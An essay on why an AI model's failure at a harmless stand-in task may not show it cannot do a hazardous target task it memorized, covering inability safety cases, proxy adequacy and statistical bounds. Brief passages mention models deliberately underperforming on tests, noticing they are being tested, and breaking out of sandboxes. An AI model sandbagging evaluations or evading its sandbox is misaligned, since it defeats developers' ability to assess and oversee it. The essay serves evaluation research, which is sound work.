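# When an AI model fails a harmless stand-in task but may have memorized the hazardous one

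## What is a benign analogue test, and why would failing one suggest that a model is safe?

A benign analogue test uses a harmless task to judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could carry out a dangerous one. The tester gives the model the harmless task, called the benign analogue, instead of the dangerous one, called the target task, because the two seem to demand the same skills. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use such tests when they assess biological, chemical and cyber hazards. If a model fails the analogue, they can cite the failure as a reason to think it is safe in that respect.

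Whether that reasoning works depends partly on how a model acquires its abilities. A large language model starts as a network of numerical parameters, or weights, with arbitrary values. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text (web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code) from the fragments before it, and keeps adjusting the weights to improve the predictions. The model learns to reproduce particular content, such as a famous poem or the steps of a common procedure, as well as skills that carry over to new text, such as doing arithmetic or finding the fault in a program. Nothing in the finished weights labels which abilities are reproduced content and which are general skills. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on smaller sets of chosen examples to make it an assistant that follows instructions and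 declines some requests. A model's prior exposure to a task is how much text in its training data bears on that task, and how directly.

### Evaluations, safety cases and inability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm, either when used by a malicious person or when acting on its own. Some evaluations are sets of exam questions. In others, the model works through a long task on a computer, or people attempt a task with its help. The large developers compare the results with thresholds they set in advance. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, which has a High and a Critical level for each type of hazard, and Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

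Test scores can justify releasing a model only when an argument connects them to a conclusion about its safety. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers in nuclear energy, aviation and the railways wrote safety cases long before anyone proposed them for AI, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's new processes.

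Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments that a safety case could contain into four types, which they illustrated with a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber may be in jail, which corresponds to control measures around an AI system. He may be honest, or a trustworthy security firm may vouch that the diamond is secure. Or he may be an infant who cannot walk yet, which corresponds to an inability argument. This argument holds that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even if it or its user tried. It is the simplest of the four, and developers rely on it more often than they state it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* calls it the implicit argument people make whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

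### Why testers use a harmless stand-in

Clymer and colleagues advise against testing the target task directly because it would be dangerous to find out whether a model can develop a biological weapon by having it develop one. It would also be unlawful, since international treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, and no ethics board would approve an experiment that would produce a working weapon if it succeeded. Even a well-meant trial with a real pathogen could end in a laboratory accident.

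Secrecy is another obstacle. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that national security concerns may keep attack methods out of the public domain, so a company's testers may not know everything the real task involves. Testers who do find something dangerous may be unable to publish it. OpenAI had two experts in pandemic science probe GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model of November 2026, for hazardous ideas. The company withheld the specific findings because publishing them could itself pose a safety risk, according to passages reproduced in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026).

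The model's training also leads it to refuse many hazardous requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes safeguards that prevent Fable, the generally available version, from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A refusal can be scored as a failure even though it doesn't measure the model's ability. A developer can avoid this problem by giving evaluators a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did for SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Researchers without that access can test only the public model, so they need a harmless task that it will attempt.

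### From a failed proxy to a safe model

Clymer and colleagues call the stand-ins proxy tasks, and they break the inability argument into six premises:

1. A red team (people who play the part of the attacker) has identified the strategies by which users, or the AI system itself, could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them is also unable to carry out those strategies.
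3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability at the proxy tasks the system has.
5. The system will remain unable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the users and systems it is meant to anticipate.

Conclusions about a harmful act can be drawn from a harmless exercise only if the proxy task is designed to connect the two, and the paper's examples do this in different ways. For a chatbot that might give a terrorist detailed instructions, the proxy is scoring above 50% on a set of questions related to bioweapon development. For a system that might support itself financially and copy itself across the internet, the proxy is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

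A benign analogue resembles the target task only in structure, so inferring that a model will fail the target because it failed the analogue assumes that the model would have to use the same skills for both. The exam and the account-opening task are not quite benign analogues. The exam questions concern the hazardous subject itself, so a model trained on that subject would tend to score higher. Opening an account is plausibly a necessary part of the larger scheme, in which case a model that cannot do it cannot carry out the scheme.

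Goemans and colleagues, some of them at the UK institute, built the step into a template for a cybersecurity safety case. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into claims specific enough to test. One is that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding or exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Because nobody will test this on a real power grid, they substitute a claim about capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. If the model cannot lift the non-expert past the apprentice's score on these challenges, they infer that it could not do so against real infrastructure.

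Goemans and colleagues call a proxy task adequate if a score below the threshold implies that the risk is of no concern. A task can qualify because it resembles the steps that a real attack requires, or because it strongly predicts success at those steps for some other reason. To set the right threshold, evaluators also need to know how people at each skill level perform with only an internet search. As evidence, Goemans and colleagues would accept experiments, expert judgement, and tests of how well someone can forecast a model's results under new conditions.

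They also name two ways this step could fail. A developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks at which its model does poorly, and adding up scores may hide abilities that show only in combination. Neither concern involves what the model saw in training. Their template does include the claim that only the choice of tasks and the threshold affect whether a proxy is adequate, but they assume this without giving evidence. If prior exposure also matters, that assumption is incomplete.

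### Which way the evidence points

Evaluators tend to conclude that a model is probably safe if it fails one of these tests. They treat a pass as inconclusive, because answering hard questions about viruses is still far from guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work. A pass usually leads to a harder test, whereas a failure reassures people, so misinterpreting a failure is the more serious error.

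The argument also depends on an earlier step, from the model's score to its real ability at the proxy task, where the asymmetry is reversed. A success shows that the model can do the task, while a failure may only mean that the tester did not get the best out of the model. Clymer and colleagues mention that careful prompting can raise performance a great deal and that more advanced systems might deliberately hold back. The second possibility has become harder to dismiss. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, more often expressed suspicion that they were in a test than any other recent Claude model did. An inability argument has to infer from a failure both that the model cannot do the proxy task and that it therefore cannot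 do the hazardous one.

The test can still suggest that a model is safe if the evidence is conservative, meaning that its likely errors overstate the danger. An engineer can check whether a footbridge will hold a crowd by loading it with sandbags that weigh more than any crowd that could fit on it. Sandbags are a poor imitation of people, but the extra weight makes the test harsher than real use, so if the bridge holds, the public can use it.

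OpenAI did something similar when it scored GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model released in October 2026 only to approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that the model got 78.3% on one test of hazardous biological knowledge, just under the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, reasoning that safety training may hide ability, and the score rose to 85.0%. With that adjustment, the model exceeded the High threshold in three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept it in the High category.

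Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety for the same purpose. The tester also sets easier versions of the task, and if the model fails even those, a moderate flaw in the proxy will not overturn the conclusion. The AI Security Institute adds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. Both remedies work when the proxy is roughly right but somewhat noisy. They help less when the proxy is systematically harder for the model than the target task, because the model could fail the proxy and still do the target task.

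### The objection

A cook has made beef Wellington hundreds of times and knows the recipe by heart. A judge who isn't allowed to ask for a Wellington asks the cook to devise a new dish that is also wrapped in pastry. It comes out raw in the middle, and the judge wrongly concludes that the cook couldn't make a Wellington either. A language model may be in the cook's position. It can do a task by the general-skill route, using reasoning and skills that would work equally well on a new task with the same structure, or by the recall route, using what it learned from text about that specific task. If its training data included detailed text about the hazardous task, but the tester invented the benign analogue, the model can use only general skill on the analogue but both routes on the hazardous task. It could then fail the harmless task and succeed at the dangerous one, even if it isn't deceiving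 anyone and the tester ran the test correctly.

How serious this objection is depends on the exposure advantage, which is how much better a model does on a familiar task than on an equally hard unfamiliar one. It also depends on transfer, the use in one task of what the model learned on another. Transfer is near if the two tasks are alike and far if they differ widely. If a model applied everything it had learned about the target task to the analogue, the objection would not hold. An open-book test, in which the tester supplies the relevant reference text with the question, would also narrow the gap between the two tasks by giving the model information about the analogue that it may not have learned in training.

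Testers still have a good reason to prefer unfamiliar tasks, since a high score on material from the training data may reflect only memory. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2, on software flaws that became public between June and August 2026. The model's knowledge stops at the end of April, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, so its strong result was not recall of the published reports. Using unfamiliar tasks is the right precaution for showing that a model has a skill, but it can backfire when testers want to show that a model lacks one, because it removes the help from memory that the model would have with a well-documented hazard.

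### Inability claims in late 2026

The argument has weakened fastest in cybersecurity. In the system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the developer's tests and safeguards, OpenAI still stated that the models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks" on hardened targets. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability for its next model. On September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at that level. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or can devise and execute a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

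A year earlier, OpenAI had stopped counting a lack of proven ability in a model's favour in biology, at least at the High level. When it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The remaining claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability mostly concern levels near the top of the companies' risk scales. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of biological tests for the High and Critical levels, and it still claims inability only for Critical. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the two companies' November cards and quoted their verdicts in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

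| Model | Hazard | Inability claim in November 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Biology | Stands at Anthropic's second biology threshold, which the company decided the model had not reached | Mowshowitz |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Cybersecurity | Stands for complete, autonomous operations with novel attack methods | Mowshowitz |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Speeding up AI research | Gone a day after release, when Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of expected progress | Mowshowitz |
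| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Cybersecurity | Gone: both models are Critical | Mowshowitz |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Biology and chemistry | Gone at High, stands at Critical | Mowshowitz |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | AI self-improvement | Gone at High | Mowshowitz |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | AI self-improvement | Stands at High | Mowshowitz |

Developers can hardly claim any more that their models lack biological knowledge. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where SecureBio puts the expert baseline at 21.6%. The remaining claims of inability rest on longer and more inventive work. Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on scenarios about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths, which look like benign analogues. Most participants thought the task impossible in that time without the model, yet no team's report has scored above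 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, criticizes the model's judgement about what is new. The experts who probed GPT-6.2 Astra similarly found that it struggles to combine known concepts into novel threats. These findings concern invention, which a malicious user would not need from the model if they wanted help with something already described in print.

The GPT-6.2 card also describes a nearly pure benign analogue test. The firm Sequitur Research had Astra plan and run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on what OpenAI calls "three benign proxy organisms", without human steering once a run had started. According to Turner, OpenAI has not yet set even an indicative threshold for that test. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear what biology result would have crossed its line. Without a threshold, OpenAI's proxy does not meet Goemans and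 colleagues' standard for an adequate one, whatever the model's training data contained.

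## When does failing the analogue justify a conclusion about the real task?

Once there is a threshold, a tester can say that a model has failed the analogue. To conclude that the model cannot do the target task, the tester must also assume that any model that can do the target would pass the analogue. This assumption is logically equivalent to the claim that any model that fails the analogue cannot do the target, so a single counterexample refutes both. A model like the cook who makes a good beef Wellington from memory but ruins every new pastry dish would be such a counterexample.

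### Success at the proxy as a necessary condition

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind capability tests and argues that regulators should make developers state and justify each one. One assumption is that success at the proxy task is necessary for success at the more complex dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart warn that if "an unanticipated alternative path" leads to the dangerous task, the proxy no longer supports a strong safety argument.

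Recall is one such path, although Barnett and Thiergart don't mention memorization in that passage. They worry more about AI systems that act on their own and might cause harm by inhuman methods that require no competence at the proxy. They think the assumption is easier to defend for misuse by people, provided evaluators understand the threats as well as attackers do. But an evaluator could know everything an attacker knows about a hazard and still choose a misleading proxy, because recall depends on what was in the model's training data.

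The companion paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) comes closer to the recall objection. It argues that a model may develop unpredictable abilities because training exposes it to far more varied information than any human encounters, and that evaluators may therefore overlook a whole type of threat. The recall objection is narrower, since it applies even when evaluators have identified the threat and built a stand-in for it.

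Treating success on a benign analogue as a necessary condition for doing the target task relies on a skill that the two tasks are supposed to share. It assumes that any model that can do the target task has the skill, and that any model with the skill will pass the analogue. The first assumption may be wrong if the model remembers the target procedure, because it may then not need the skill. Poor testing undermines the second, because a skilled model can fail a badly run test. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in one benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Better tools would not have shown whether a model could do some other task from memory.

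Goemans and colleagues call the step from a real task to its stand-in a substitution, and they add a side-claim that the test represents real conditions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which includes a safety case for a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5, writes some substitutions as equations, such as one that sets human stealth capabilities equal to AI stealth capabilities. A safety case that uses a benign analogue would need to equate the model's ability at the analogue with its ability at the target, and a difference in the model's prior exposure to the two tasks is a reason to doubt that equation.

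Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, describe the same difficulty when they ask what a set of tests must cover. Either the tests cover every relevant capability, or the developer must be confident that poor results on the existing tests predict poor results on the missing ones. They caution that a capability, or the lack of one, often doesn't transfer straightforwardly between related tasks. When testers use a benign analogue, the hazardous task is always among the missing tests.

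### A calculation with two routes

The necessary condition allows no exceptions, and few real tests would meet it. A failure can still be good evidence without being proof, and a small calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

Suppose a tester thinks a model has a probability g = 0.3 of having enough general skill for both the analogue and the target, and a probability r = 0.1 of being able to do the target by recall, which doesn't help with the analogue. Assume for now that the two are independent. The model can do the target if it has the skill, the recall, or both, so the probability that it can do the target is 1 − (1 − g)(1 − r) = 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37.

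If the test is perfect, failing the analogue rules out general skill but doesn't change the probability of recall, so the probability that the model can do the target task drops from 0.37 to 0.10.

Suppose instead that the test misses a real general skill one time in ten. The model may have failed because it lacks the skill (probability 0.7) or because it has the skill and the test missed it (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03). The chance that it has the skill is therefore 0.03 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.04. Including the chance that it could succeed through recall raises the probability that it can do the target task to 0.14. A tester who forgot about recall would report 0.04, less than a third of the right figure.

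*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats the missed-skill part of this problem more generally. It models test uncertainty with a "test sensitivity" function, which testers can use to calculate how likely they are to miss a system that has crossed a danger threshold. The calculation here uses a miss rate of one in ten in place of that function. The table shows the results for three values of r, with g held at 0.3.

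| Chance of recall (r) | How often the test misses real skill | Chance the model can do the target, before the test | The same, after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | Never | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | Never | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

A failed analogue is useful evidence even when the model might have memorized the target, because the failure lowers the estimate in every row. But the estimate never falls below r. With r at 0.1 and a miss rate of one in ten, a second failed analogue lowers the estimate from 0.14 to about 0.104 and a third to about 0.100, assuming each test misses real skill independently of the others. Further analogues of the same kind change almost nothing. The margin of safety that Clymer and colleagues recommend has the same limit. A model with real skill is unlikely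 to fail an easy version of the analogue, so using easy versions reduces the miss rate but doesn't affect r.

Whether a floor of 0.10 is tolerable depends on how much the developer needs from the inability argument. The Gemini safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* aims to show that the probability of harm is below 1 in 40,000, using three separate arguments, one of which is inability. If the three were independent and equally strong, each could be wrong roughly 1 time in 34 and still meet the target. An inability argument that was wrong 1 time in 10 would be much too weak. The Gemini case is about deliberate sabotage by the agent, where recall probably matters less, but the arithmetic is the same for a documented hazard. According to the safety case, the 1 in 40,000 figure needs more justification, and the inability argument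 is expected to be removed from any future version.

The floor stays at r only because the calculation treats skill and recall as independent, and they may well not be. A stronger model, trained on more text, might be better at both. Suppose a model with general skill has a 0.2 chance of being able to recall the target and a model without it has a chance of about 0.057, which still gives 0.1 overall. A failure on a perfect test then lowers the estimate from 0.34 to about 0.06, because a model that lacks the skill is also less likely to have memorized the target. If skill and recall tended to exclude each other, the floor would be higher than r. The tester can't learn how the two are related from the failed analogue and needs evidence about memory instead.

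### Undercutting and rebutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of evidence that can defeat a reasonable inference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains. Rebutting evidence is a reason to think the conclusion is false. Undercutting evidence is a reason to doubt that the original evidence supports the conclusion. In Pollock's example, an observer thinks an object is red because it looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. Red things also look red in red light, so the observer has lost the reason for thinking the object is red but has no new reason to think it is another colour.

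Weak transfer between the target and the analogue works like the red lamp. If what a model has learned about the target barely helps it on the analogue, failing the analogue is weaker evidence about the target, and the developer has less reason to call the model safe. This does not show that the model is dangerous. Even if the test were worthless, the estimate would only return to 0.37, its value before the test.

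To rebut the inability claim, a critic needs evidence that the model can do the target task, or at least that it has probably memorized what the task requires. Accurate, detailed answers about the hazardous procedure would count. Finding a full account of the procedure in the training data would also count, though less strongly, since a model doesn't retain everything in its training text. If such a finding led the tester to raise r from 0.1 to 0.5, the estimate after a failure on a perfect test would rise from 0.10 to 0.50. Even with the same failure on the analogue, the model would then look more dangerous than it did before anyone tested it.

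In a safety case, the developer has to show that the model is safe, so a critic who undercuts the main evidence defeats the argument, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The developer can't answer by running more analogues of the same kind, because the critic disputes what failing them shows. The developer would need evidence that performance on the analogue predicts performance on the real task, or evidence about whether the model can recall the real task's solution. A critic who claims that the model can probably do the real task also needs evidence, and weak transfer between the tasks isn't enough on its own.

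### When failure is a bad sign

Failing the analogue is evidence that a model is dangerous only if models that can do the target task fail the analogue more often than models that can't.

In the two-route calculation, a model that can do the target is never more likely to fail the analogue than one that can't. A model that can't do the target has neither route, so it lacks general skill and always fails the analogue. With a miss rate of one in ten, a model that can do the target fails the analogue about 27% of the time. A worse test would narrow this gap but not reverse it.

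For the gap to reverse, some models must pass the analogue but be unable to do the target. Suppose there are 100 models, 20 of them trained heavily on the literature of one hazard. All 20 can do the target from memory, but they reason poorly about anything new, and 16 of them fail the analogue. The other 80 are better general reasoners, and 32 of them fail the analogue. Their developers removed every text about the hazard from their training data, and none of them can do the target because it depends on a fact they can't work out. Across all 100 models, 20% can do the target. Among the 48 that fail the analogue, 16 can, or about 33%.

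Deliberate underperformance could have the same effect if a capable model recognised what the analogue stood for and held back while a weaker one tried its best. In either case, a tester would need specific evidence that failures are concentrated among the capable models before treating a failed analogue as a warning. Without that evidence, it is reasonable to treat the failure as weak reassurance.

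### Which task is more familiar

The discussion so far has assumed that the target task is familiar to the model and the analogue is new. But if a tester builds the analogue from common laboratory practice, the model may know the analogue better than the target. Journals, manuals and teaching sites cover ordinary laboratory work extensively, while authors, publishers and governments keep some hazardous methods out of print, and developers can remove published ones from the training data.

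Suppose a model can also solve the analogue by recall, with probability a, and that any model able to recall the less documented task can also recall the better documented one. If the analogue is at least as well documented as the target, a model that fails a perfect test of the analogue can't recall the target either, so the floor disappears and the necessary condition holds. If the target is better documented, the floor is (r − a) ÷ (1 − a). With r at 0.5, the floor is 0.44 when a is 0.1 and 0.17 when a is 0.4.

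Real memory is less orderly than that. A model may retain an obscure passage and lose a common one, so the true floor probably lies somewhere between this figure and r. The direction of the error is clear all the same, provided the two tasks are about equally hard:

- If the target is more familiar than the analogue, failures understate the danger, and the test isn't conservative evidence.
- If the analogue is more familiar, the test's likely errors overstate the danger, and a failure is conservative evidence that the model can't do the target.

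Help from memory is an advantage for a tester who wants to rely on a failure, because failing despite that help is stronger evidence of inability. It also causes more false alarms, since some models will pass from memory without any skill that would carry over to the target. Testers usually worry about memorization because it inflates scores, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats that warning.

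The training data for Evo, a family of DNA models, deliberately exclude the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the models start out poor at predicting how mutations affect those viruses. If a tester used a virus that infects bacteria as the analogue, Evo's training data would probably cover the analogue better than the target, so failing the analogue would be good evidence that Evo would fail the real task too. If a chatbot trained on most of the public internet failed the same analogue, that might not be good evidence. How familiar a task is depends on the model's training data, so testers can't certify an analogue once and reuse it for every model.

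Another case is a biology troubleshooting test from the research company FutureHouse. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* explains that models were given a laboratory protocol, told what had gone wrong and asked to find the fault. Models at the time performed well below the level of a PhD researcher, and the essay describes a hypothetical developer who is relieved by this result and releases the model. The test is part of LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's set of biology tasks, which draws on published information general to biology work, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Judged only by the model's likely exposure to the material, a failure there should count for more than a failure on a task the tester has just invented. But a familiar analogue can still be a poor one if it doesn't resemble the target. Epoch AI rates LAB-Bench well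 below the Virology Capabilities Test as a guide to real danger, partly because its problems seem more artificial and less challenging, and partly because the virology test covers unwritten practical knowledge relevant to making animal pathogens.

Another way to match exposure is to take the proxy from the same literature as the target. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) did this with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards. The team judged 122 of the biology questions too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private set. Two open models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. The team had used the public benchmark to guide that training. Knowledge of the more sensitive material therefore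 seems to have risen and fallen with knowledge of the less sensitive material, so failing the public set would have been fair evidence of failing the private one. The result covers only two models, and it concerns their answers to questions rather than their ability to carry out a task. Matching exposure this way also puts the proxy closer to the hazard, and distance from the hazard is what makes a benign analogue attractive.

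Proposals for choosing proxies do not yet include familiarity as a criterion. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to validate the proxies used in studies of uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm. Researchers would rate each task on 18 dimensions, such as complexity, time horizon, the biology or programming it requires and how reversible its effects are, and calculate a similarity score for each pair of tasks. They would then check whether uplift on the proxy predicts uplift on the target when the two are similar enough. None of the dimensions measures how much the model's training data contained about either task. The closest, expertise and breadth of information, describe what the task demands.

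Vaccaro and colleagues' worked example compares a protocol for making a harmless protein with a plan for acquiring dual-use materials. The similarity is 0.78, which their formula converts into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. They say they assumed the formula's parameters for illustration. Reusing those parameters would be unwise because they would give even a proxy with zero similarity a 68% chance of being valid.

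Adding exposure as a nineteenth dimension would help, but the method would still judge a proxy by correlation, which a constant gap doesn't affect. Suppose recall made a model score 20 percentage points higher on every target than on its proxy. The two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, yet a tester who treated a low proxy score as the target score would underestimate the model every time. The tester also needs to estimate the size of the gap, called the exposure advantage, which requires experiments designed to measure it.

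### Chance failures on the analogue

Testers can also be wrong about whether the model can do the analogue, because it may fail every attempt by chance. A model that succeeds on average once in 50 attempts will fail ten in a row about 80% of the time.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats this as a problem in hypothesis testing. The tester chooses a threshold success rate, p₀, runs n independent trials and counts the successes. The tester can credibly conclude that the model's true rate is below p₀ if so few successes would be very unlikely at that rate or any higher one. A model with success rate p₀ fails all n trials with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. If the tester requires this probability to be below 5%, ruling out a success rate of 10% takes 29 straight failures, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

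A developer who makes several claims of inability at once needs more failures to support each one, because each claim is another chance to be wrong. The Bonferroni correction, one of the adjustments that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt to this problem, divides the permitted error among the claims. For ten capabilities, it raises the number of failures required for each from 299 to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential procedure that lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, which reduces the number of trials by up to 40% on average when the capability is absent. They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited findings of inability rested on too little data to support the policy claims attached to them.

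A sample of any size supports conclusions only about tasks like those in it. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. It will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but the tasks an attacker faces don't come from the set. Similarly, a tester who sees 299 straight failures on varied analogues can put the model's success rate on such analogues below 1%. (If all 299 were attempts at one analogue, the bound would apply only to that analogue.) The recall probability of 0.10 in the earlier calculation would stay the same. It measures the tester's uncertainty about whether the model has memorized the target, and attempts at other tasks provide no evidence about that if the routes are independent.

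In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (ICML 2026), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when tests on part of a family of tasks can support a guarantee about the whole family. If the tasks arise at random in several environments, a guarantee across all of them is sometimes possible. The number of tests required depends on how much the environments differ, and the near-optimal methods they derive assume that the environments overlap. For rule-like capabilities that must hold in the worst case, they prove impossibility results. The overlap assumption seems unlikely to hold when the model has seen the target task in training but none of the analogues, however many analogues the tester runs.

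## Why is the same inference safer for human learners?

Teachers make this kind of inference every day. A student who can't balance any of the chemical equations on a test would probably fail on the ones the teacher left out. Few teachers worry that the student has memorized exactly those, because they know roughly what the student has studied. Psychologists who study transfer need to know this more precisely, and the checks they use are usually unavailable to people testing AI models.

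### How transfer experiments work

In a basic transfer experiment, a researcher teaches people one task and then tests them on another. A good score on the second task doesn't show transfer by itself, because some people may have been able to do it already. The researcher can check for this by giving a pretest on the second task before teaching, or by using a control group that takes the test without being taught.

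In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested people before and after they practised marking every word on a page that contained both e and s. People practised until they were much faster, and the tests used other words and letters. The practice helped more with pairs that shared a letter with the practised pair, such as s and p, than with pairs that shared none, such as a and n. In another experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They improved a good deal, but their guesses for other shapes improved less, and some people's did not improve at all. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task probably improves another only where the two have "identical elements". If they were right, a learner's knowledge of the target's particular facts would not affect their score on a benign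 analogue that shared the target's techniques but none of those facts.

### The fortress and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) used a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would stop a large force but not small groups, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive together.

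Only 8% of the 50 students who hadn't read the story found the solution. Of the 47 who had the story in front of them and knew it might help, 76% did. In a later experiment, students memorized the fortress story and two irrelevant ones before they saw the puzzle. When told that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students (92%) solved it. Without the hint, 3 of 15 did (20%), and Gick and Holyoak thought that probably only one of the three had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally well.

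Those groups were small. Pedone (2001) gives typical rates from this work and a 1983 follow-up: about 10% with no story, 30% with a very dissimilar story, and roughly another 50% after a hint. Novick and Holyoak (1991) take such a gap to mean that people have trouble retrieving the relevant knowledge on their own.

Suppose a tester wanted to know whether the students could tell a general how to take the fortress, and used the tumour puzzle as the stand-in. The 15 students who got no hint had just written out the fortress story from memory, yet 12 of them failed the puzzle. If the tester concluded that those 12 couldn't solve the general's problem, he would be wrong about nearly all of them, if not all, because they could recall the general's solution even though they didn't apply it to the tumour.

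Failure was more informative among students who had never learned the general's plan. Gick and Holyoak gave 45 students the fortress problem without its solution, then the tumour puzzle. Of the 22 who thought of the general's plan, 9 also solved the tumour puzzle, compared with 3 of the 23 who did not. So 13% of the students who failed the fortress problem solved the tumour puzzle, while 27% of all students did.

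The inference is weaker in the other direction. About 49% of the students solved the fortress problem, and so did 39% of those who failed the tumour puzzle. The fortress problem was the easier of the two, which supports Clymer and colleagues' advice to include easier versions of a proxy. The number of students was small, and the instructions encouraged them to use the first problem on the second, which probably made the two results more closely related than they would be in an ordinary test. Even with no prior exposure, failing one problem was only moderate evidence that a student would fail the other.

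### Near and far transfer

The fortress and the tumour have the same structure but come from very different subjects, so it isn't obvious whether to call the transfer near or far. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that researchers had spent a century disagreeing about far transfer partly because they hadn't specified in what respects their tasks differed. They proposed nine dimensions. Three concern what is transferred: the type of skill, the change in performance that the researcher looks for, and the demands on memory. The other six concern the context:

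- the field of knowledge
- the physical setting
- the time between learning and use
- the purpose, such as schoolwork or everyday life
- whether people work alone or with others
- the form of the task, such as a written exam or a conversation

The review *Transfer* gives the example of a student who learns basic genetics and, over the winter break, talks with a relative about the chance that a baby will have brown eyes. The field of knowledge is almost the same, but the setting and the form of the task are quite different. Barnett and Ceci think no single figure can describe how much far transfer occurs. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but no tests of other important conditions.

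A shared subject doesn't guarantee near transfer. In one experiment the review describes, students applied what they had learned about bats' wings to the design of aircraft. In another, students failed to transfer between two ideas from the same section of a textbook chapter on evolution. A tester who picks a benign analogue from the same branch of biology as the target may also have picked a distant one, so the tester needs to know which skills and facts the two tasks share.

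### The missing pretest

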